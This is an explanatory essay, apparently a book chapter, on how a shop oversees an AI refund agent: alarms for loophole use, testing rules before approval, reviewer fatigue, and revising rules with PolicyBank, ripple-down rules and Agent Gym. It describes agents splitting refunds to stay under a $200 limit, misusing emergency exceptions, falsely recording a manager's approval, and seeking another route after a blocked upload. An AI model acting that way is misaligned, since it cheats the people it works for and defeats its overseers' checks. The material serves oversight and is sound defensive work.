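A score can also stop rising while the exploitation continues. In the longer training runs by Liu and colleagues, the best scores mostly levelled off early, but the model kept finding new loopholes for 100 rounds. An overseer who starts watching after the scores level off will have no exploitation-free baseline for comparison.

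The number of payments under one permission rises sooner, but a snowstorm or a big sale can raise it too. This number also does not reveal an agent that uses the permission as often as before but for the wrong cases. A drift chart would show the increase a little earlier than a simple daily count, but it would have the same weaknesses.

Payments that bunch just below $200 are more direct evidence that the limit is affecting what the agent does. But if the shop sells many products for $199, honest refunds will bunch there too, so the overseer should compare each payment with the price of the order. An agent that splits a $250 refund into two payments of $125 won't cause bunching just below $200.

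A fall in questions is easy to overlook because it looks like progress. If the agent normally asks about two expensive refunds a day, two days without a question will happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The signal is much weaker if the agent splits only some refunds and asks about the rest. An overseer can do better by listing every lost parcel worth more than $200 and checking that she made a decision on each. Doing this nightly would reveal the first split refund that evening, but would miss any order recorded with the wrong value.

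Emergency exceptions should be counted separately. Suppose the shop lets the agent exceed the limit when a buyer faces hardship and the overseer is unreachable, and these conditions normally arise once a week. Four or more uses in a week would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so four uses could trigger an alarm. An agent that used the exception for both expensive parcels each day would reach four on the second day. A genuine crisis would also trigger the alarm, and an agent that misused the exception once a month would probably go undetected.

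The overseer shouldn't accept the agent's stated reason for using an exception. In *Unfinished-Bench*, one agent falsely recorded that a finance chief had approved a document by email, then submitted the document to a regulator. The shop can instead check the agent's claims, such as that the overseer was unreachable at the time, against other records.

All these signals come after the agent has acted, so none passes the test. The check on total refunds per order passes, but only if the overseer already knows about the gap.

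### Looking for loopholes before approval

The shop can start by checking the rule for clauses that allow more than one defensible answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) combines this reading with a later check of agents' records. In one example, agents disagreed over whether upgrading a passenger's cabin first made the flight eligible for changes. Five of the paper's 17 loopholes were confirmed by both stages. The study found that correcting individual test tasks left the ambiguous clauses in place to cause new conflicts, so an overseer should correct the clause itself.

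Someone reading the draft rule may miss that two permitted payments can add up to more than a limit allows, so the shop should also have an agent search for such gaps. It can build a copy of its payment system with imaginary money, give the agent the draft rule, and score the agent on the tickets it closes. The overseer has to define what counts as a failure, such as a buyer receiving more than $200 for one parcel without her approval. She then checks how the agent produced each failure.

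Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked for a plan that would score well. The shop should therefore give its test agent the same incentives as the real one. The difference between the two conditions in *Unfinished-Bench* suggests that a test without pressure to finish could make the rule look safer than it is.

In tax law, it can be hard to judge what such a search finds. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed 36 known US strategies for reducing tax. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal of each strategy, but not its steps. A tax expert judged that 18 of the 72 strategies the models wrote would fully work.

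One of the 18 appears to be new. A taxpayer joins an investment fund that holds two opposite bets, so one loses what the other gains. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer has the largest share. Other members then put in more money, so most of the later gain goes to them. As with the split refund, each step looks permissible unless someone considers the steps together.

Models were much worse at recognising strategies that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that the strategy would fail. Three reasoning models each rated between 12 and 20 of the 36 altered versions as viable. Their grades for newly written strategies also agreed poorly with the expert's (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). An expert needed at least nine hours to construct and check each known strategy. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so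 newer ones may do better.

The shop's task is easier because it can try each suspected loophole in its test system and see whether the money goes out. The overseer only has to judge cases where it is unclear what she wants, such as whether a goodwill credit should count towards the $200 limit.

Closing one loophole may lead the agent to another. Liu and colleagues turned each successful exploit into a new clause and continued training. Many of these clauses blocked the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, and the model found ways to comply while doing much the same thing. Penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found. If the shop banned two refunds on one order on the same day, the agent could send the second just after midnight. A limit on the total paid for each parcel would remove the advantage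 of splitting the refund.

A search that finds nothing gives only limited reassurance. The trained model in the regulation experiment missed 39% of the known loopholes. If the shop runs 1,000 independent tests on ordinary tickets without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 500 decisions a day, that could still mean about 1.5 failures a day.

The shop would learn more by running all 1,000 tests on lost parcels worth over $200. With two such parcels a day, the same bound allows at most one failure about every five and a half months. The bound holds only while the agent and its incentives stay as they were in the tests. If the agent keeps learning from its ticket scores, it also keeps searching, and the shop would have to repeat the tests. The tests would also miss any gap that opens later, such as the one the carrier's change creates in case A.

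## From an alarm to a revised rule

Suppose the slower alarm goes off in case A on the evening of day 8, when the share of refunded parcels that later arrived crosses the 5% trigger. The agent has issued 720 refunds since the carrier changed its practice, and 400 of them were wrong. So far the overseer knows only that too many "lost" parcels are turning up. The agent will issue another 90 refunds tomorrow unless she acts tonight.

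### What the agent does in the meantime

She first decides what the agent should do by default until the rule is revised. She can stop all refunds, have the agent ask about each one, or let it keep applying only the part of the rule that nobody doubts. That part might cover parcels last scanned at least ten days ago, since the carrier used to wait that long.

Stopping does little harm in case A. Buyers used to wait at least ten days after the last scan, and the carrier now marks parcels lost after two. A pause of up to eight days therefore leaves buyers no worse off than in January, although some will complain because they can see that their parcel is marked "lost".

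Other rules are more dangerous to suspend. If the shop also sold insulin and the agent's rule for replacing lost parcels was suspended for a five-day review, a customer could run out. An agent that stops halfway through a task can also do harm, for example by cancelling an order before it has sent the replacement. Suspending a prohibition removes a protection, just as letting it expire does, so the overseer should normally keep a doubtful prohibition in force. She should also keep a doubtful requirement if little is lost by obeying it. For a permission, she has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a wrong action, and consider which she could undo.

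Some options fall between allowing an action and blocking it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software between an agent and its tools that can allow an action, block it, alter it or pass it to a person. For example, the software might cap a payment, so the shop could pay $50 now and the rest after the review.

Whatever she chooses has to cover other ways of reaching the same result. If the shop stops refunds, it should also stop goodwill credits for the same parcels. Agents look for another path after a refusal, and a practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) could not tell whether an agent that had done so still respected the boundary. Anthropic reports that in its own offices, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic reviewer blocked the attempt.

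### How well people answer when the agent asks

Asking each time would send the overseer 90 prompts a day, 50 of them about parcels that are only late. How many of those she would catch depends on how attentive she is.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. If ℓ is the number of requests she has reviewed and C her capacity, the chance that she catches a dangerous one is

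r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

She catches everything up to C requests, and then her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches one in five. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents and found that, past a certain point, more requests made the system less safe. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when she was sent every action, compared with 42% when she was sent 64% of the actions.

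Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody fitted the formula to data from real people. The formula also assumes that a reviewer makes no mistakes at the start of the day, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

Turan's reviewer, with a capacity of 25, would let through about 20 of the shop's 50 wrong refunds a day. If the overseer only matched the average of Anthropic's testers, she would let through 43.

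| Interim default | Prompts a day | Wrong refunds a day | Buyers whose parcels are really lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all refunds | 0 | 0 | Wait until the review ends |
| Ask each time | 90 | About 20 to 43 | Wait for her answer |
| Refund only ten days after the last scan | 0 | 0 for at least eight days | Wait about as long as in January |

Showing people fewer prompts does not guarantee better answers. In Yan's experiment, the rule-writers approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while people who had to decide on every action approved 40%. This could be partly because participants who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. But 31 of the 35 rule-writers were asked about a $25 airport lounge pass, and 19 said yes. Even if the other four would all have refused, 54% of the rule-writers would have approved the pass, compared with 32% of those who decided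 on every action. Perhaps people who have set a rule to "ask" feel that they have already been careful.

Prompts also fail when they omit information the user needs. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports of damage involved uninformative prompts, which typically showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, dropping output targets, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from an approval. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise, because those who no longer ask questions have probably stopped reviewing. The shop could measure attention more directly by occasionally adding a test ticket with an obvious error.

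Software could answer the prompts instead. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, and the testers blocked only six commands that it would have allowed. But the dangerous commands in that experiment were plainly dangerous. A refund for a late parcel looks like every other refund, so a general-purpose reviewer might well approve it.

For case A, the overseer chooses the ten-day limit. It needs no prompts and gives her at least eight days to find the cause, since a parcel marked lost on day 9 will not reach ten days until day 17.

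### Whether the rule or the agent was at fault

She then takes a refunded parcel that later arrived and checks whether the written rule allowed the refund based on the record. If it didn't, the agent made a mistake, and a new rule would not help. If it did, she checks whether the record was accurate, because the carrier may have mistakenly marked this one parcel as lost. The rule is at fault only if the record was accurate and she still rejects the result.

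To find gaps in written policies, Choi and colleagues ran four models on the same customer-service tasks and selected the tasks that all four consistently failed. They then inspected those failures, with help from a language model, to separate flawed policies from tasks that were merely hard. The shop could similarly replay the disputed ticket with several models. If only its own agent issues the refund, the fault is probably in the agent. If all of them issue it, the overseer should suspect the rule, though different models can misread a rule in the same way.

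In case A they would all issue it. She can then go through the rule clause by clause. The $200 limit still makes sense, but "when the carrier marks a parcel lost" does not, because the tracking records show that the carrier now marks parcels lost two days after the last scan.

### How PolicyBank learns from corrections

Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank to do this work automatically. They started from τ-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Earlier audits had found tasks whose official answers contradicted that policy. Choi and colleagues kept these contradictions, treating the policy as flawed and the official answer as what the company wanted.

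They found four gaps affecting ten tasks. Three are the earlier examples involving flight compensation, travel insurance and the missing exception for a broken chair. The fourth is another missing exception. The airline's policy forbids any change of destination, but the airline would let a customer switch between two New York airports.

They wrote three variants of each affected task. One reduces the problem to the gap alone, another involves a different customer or product, and the third adds complications such as a change of subject. This produced 21 new airline tasks and nine new retail tasks.

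PolicyBank keeps a set of notes on when and how the agent may use each tool. After a task, a second model reads the record of that task and a developer's feedback, then adds a note, revises one, or makes no change. The agent looks up the relevant notes during later conversations. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's success rates in the airline tests, with 1 meaning success every time.

| What the agent had | New gap tasks, one attempt | New gap tasks, four successes in four attempts | Original tasks, one attempt |
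|---|---|---|---|
| The written policy alone | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Notes based on pass-or-fail feedback | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Notes based on feedback with explanations | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| A clarification written by a person | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement came from the explanations. A mark of "fail" does not identify the clause that caused the failure, and an agent that had only such marks never learned to handle the gaps reliably. An overseer who rejects a refund should therefore write a sentence explaining why. The human-written clarification was also far more consistent than the notes, which matters for an agent that will apply the result thousands of times.

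The score of 0.01 exaggerates how poorly agents perform, because Choi and colleagues built these tasks around failures they had already observed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.30 on the same airline tasks with the written policy alone, and PolicyBank raised that to 0.72. The variants also came right after the task that revealed the gap, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would recognise the problem months later.

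PolicyBank's handling of the insurance gap shows how a revision can go wrong. The agent took "health or weather reasons" literally and refused a customer who had a different acceptable reason. After the developer's feedback, PolicyBank broadened the note. The agent then handled the variants correctly but let an ineligible customer cancel voluntarily. Feedback on that case led to a third version, which covered unforeseen reasons but not voluntary ones.

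Choi and colleagues call the third version the true requirement, but their materials are inconsistent about what that requirement is. The clarification in their appendix allows any reason the customer states, and in one of the variants the agent is supposed to accept a "change of plans". This looks like Hart's difficulty again, since even people who set out to write down what the airline wanted had not settled on one answer.

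To find gaps, PolicyBank depends on a developer who tests the agent before deployment, notices a bad result and flags it. Nobody would have flagged case A, because the carrier changed its practice after the shop tested the agent. Choi and colleagues suggest using the method after deployment too, but leave the problem of wrong or malicious feedback to future work.

The agent may also learn to ask fewer questions. PolicyBank's instructions count a task as failed if the agent passed the customer to a person when it could have helped. A shop that wants warnings should score a well-founded question as a success.

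### Storing each exception with its case

An older method, ripple-down rules, guards against revisions that break something else. Paul Compton and colleagues developed it in the late 1980s while maintaining a system that interpreted thyroid tests. When an expert disagrees with the system's conclusion, she adds an exception to the existing rule without changing the rule itself. The system stores the case that prompted the exception.

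*Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes the structure as a tree with two kinds of branch. If a case satisfies a rule, it moves along the "except" branch, which leads to any exceptions. If it doesn't, it moves along the "false" branch to an alternative rule. The last rule it satisfied gives the conclusion. If the overseer has decided to split the loss on seized parcels with the buyer, the shop's tree might look like this.

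| Rule | Condition | Conclusion | "Except" branch | "False" branch | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any ticket | Ask the overseer | Rule 1 | None | None |
| 1 | Marked lost, $200 or less | Refund | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | January parcel, 12 days since last scan |
| 2 | Fewer than ten days since last scan | Wait | None | None | Late parcel, two days since last scan |
| 3 | Seized by customs, $200 or less | Refund half | None | None | First seized parcel |

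A late parcel satisfies rules 0, 1 and 2, so the agent waits. The January parcel satisfies 0 and 1 but not 2, so the agent still pays. A seized parcel fails rule 1 and goes to rule 3.

When the overseer adds rule 2, the system compares the late parcel with the January parcel stored under rule 1. She has to name a condition that is true of the late parcel but not of the January one, and the obvious choice is the number of days since the last scan. The tree is easy to extend while it is in use because the exception can only affect cases that previously fell under rule 1, so she doesn't have to consider any others.

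The check protects only earlier answers. It would not have prevented PolicyBank's mistake with voluntary cancellations unless the system had already stored a case where one was correctly refused. It also relies on stored answers being right, although they can go stale like any rule. If the record lacked the scan date, no condition could distinguish the January parcel from the late one, so the overseer would need to add a field or retire the old case.

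An expert adds an exception only after noticing a wrong conclusion. PKS sells software of this kind to medical laboratories, and its *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017) adds two safeguards. An expert must approve the first report of each kind before the laboratory releases it. The laboratory may then automate identical reports, but the expert should regularly review a sample of every type, because the software may approve a report for a case she has never considered. The first safeguard would bring the case of a seized parcel to the attention of the shop's overseer. The second would help with late parcels if she checked whether the sampled parcels had arrived.

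### Rules that a model drafts and a person approves

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects an agent's output with a separate layer of rules, without modifying the agent. An expert describes an error in ordinary language, a language model proposes a rule to correct it, and a person decides whether to accept the rule.

Ordinary software then checks the draft's format and whether the rule applies to the case the expert complained about. If it doesn't, the model broadens the rule. The software also runs the rule on a sample of past cases. If it matches cases it was not meant to cover, the model adds narrowing conditions, such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts. If unintended matches remain after three rounds, the expert receives them with a warning. No rule takes effect until she approves it. The system backs up the rulebook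 before each change and records who approved the rule and which cases prompted it.

PolicyBank updates its notes without this approval, and its first insurance revision was too broad. Agent Gym seems more likely to produce rules that are too narrow, because it counts every other past case that matches as collateral. In case A, hundreds of other refunds were wrong for the same reason and ought to match. A model told to eliminate all other matches might draft a rule that covers only parcels worth between $140 and $160 sent to one postcode. The overseer has to tell the system which matches she wants.

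Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues provide a working version for processing invoices but no performance figures. This version does not yet track how well each rule works or give rules expiry dates, so a correction could become stale without anyone noticing. They propose flagging rules that have matched nothing for some time, which would catch unused corrections but miss stale ones that still match cases every day.

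### A revised refund rule for case A

The overseer's first draft reads:

*Refund up to $200 without asking when the carrier has marked a parcel lost and at least ten days have passed since its last scan. If fewer days have passed, tell the buyer when the ten days will end and check again then. If the record shows no scan, ask.*

She tests the draft on two groups of past tickets. The first contains the 560 refunds from the two weeks before the carrier's change. All of them came at least ten days after the last scan, so the draft gives the same results as the old rule. The second contains the 720 refunds since the change, which the draft would have held. By day 8, 50 of the late parcels in this group have arrived, between six and nine days after their last scan. The draft would have prevented all 50 of those refunds, so it passes.

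It passes partly because the data are recent. The first parcels marked under the new practice were scanned two days before day 1, so by day 8 only nine days have passed since those scans. No late parcel in the test has had time to arrive after the ten-day limit.

The last of the 50 late parcels refunded on day 1 arrives on day 14. If the overseer repeats the test on day 15, she finds that about half of them took 11 to 15 days. The draft rule will refund parcels like these unless the carrier scans them again along the way. The old ten-day limit worked because the carrier spent those days searching, which it no longer does. Under the draft, no parcel marked since day 8 can be refunded before day 17, so she finds the flaw before it causes a wrong refund.

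She now has to choose between keeping the ten-day limit and raising it to 16 days. Keeping it would cause about 25 wrong refunds a day, which cost $1,250 at $50 each. Raising it would prevent them, but 40 buyers a day whose parcels really are lost would wait up to six days longer than in January. Tests on past cases can't show how much that wait matters.

Suppose she chooses 16 days. The new limit conflicts with the stored January parcel, which the agent refunded after 12 days. A ripple-down system would flag the conflict, and she would have to retire that case because the refund was right only while the carrier searched. Another test, with a parcel scanned again on day 15, confirms that the new scan restarts the count.

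### Approval, distribution and past actions

Approving the revised rule is a better use of her attention than answering 90 prompts. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, although they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety. She should see the old and new wording side by side, the number of past tickets on which the two versions give different results, and a few examples of each difference. Past approvals are weak evidence that the old answers were right, because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

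The agent should not be able to approve the change itself. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, a fixed program checks every proposed change of permissions against a written specification. The agent that coordinates the work cannot widen its own limits, and someone independent of that agent must authorise a new specification. They ran a prototype 150 times, but a script approved every request that needed a person. The runs therefore show that the software pauses for approval, but not that people would decide well.

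The shop then has to replace the rule in every copy of the agent. A copy that read the old rule at the start of a long session may keep using it, so the payment software should check the rule's version before each refund and reject any request made under the old one. It should also record the version with each refund, so that the overseer can find every refund made under a faulty rule.

She still has to deal with the 720 refunds from the first eight days. The last of the late parcels they cover will not arrive until day 21, so she can't separate the 400 wrong refunds from the rest before then. The wrong refunds cost the shop about $20,000. She may ask the buyers to return the money, or decide that the goodwill is worth more.

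If a faulty rule had made the agent refuse people, the affected customers would be harder to find, because a refusal leaves no payment to trace. In all the gaps that Choi and colleagues found, the written policy denied customers something the company wanted them to have. A shop with such a rule would have to search its closed tickets for buyers it had refused, then write to them.
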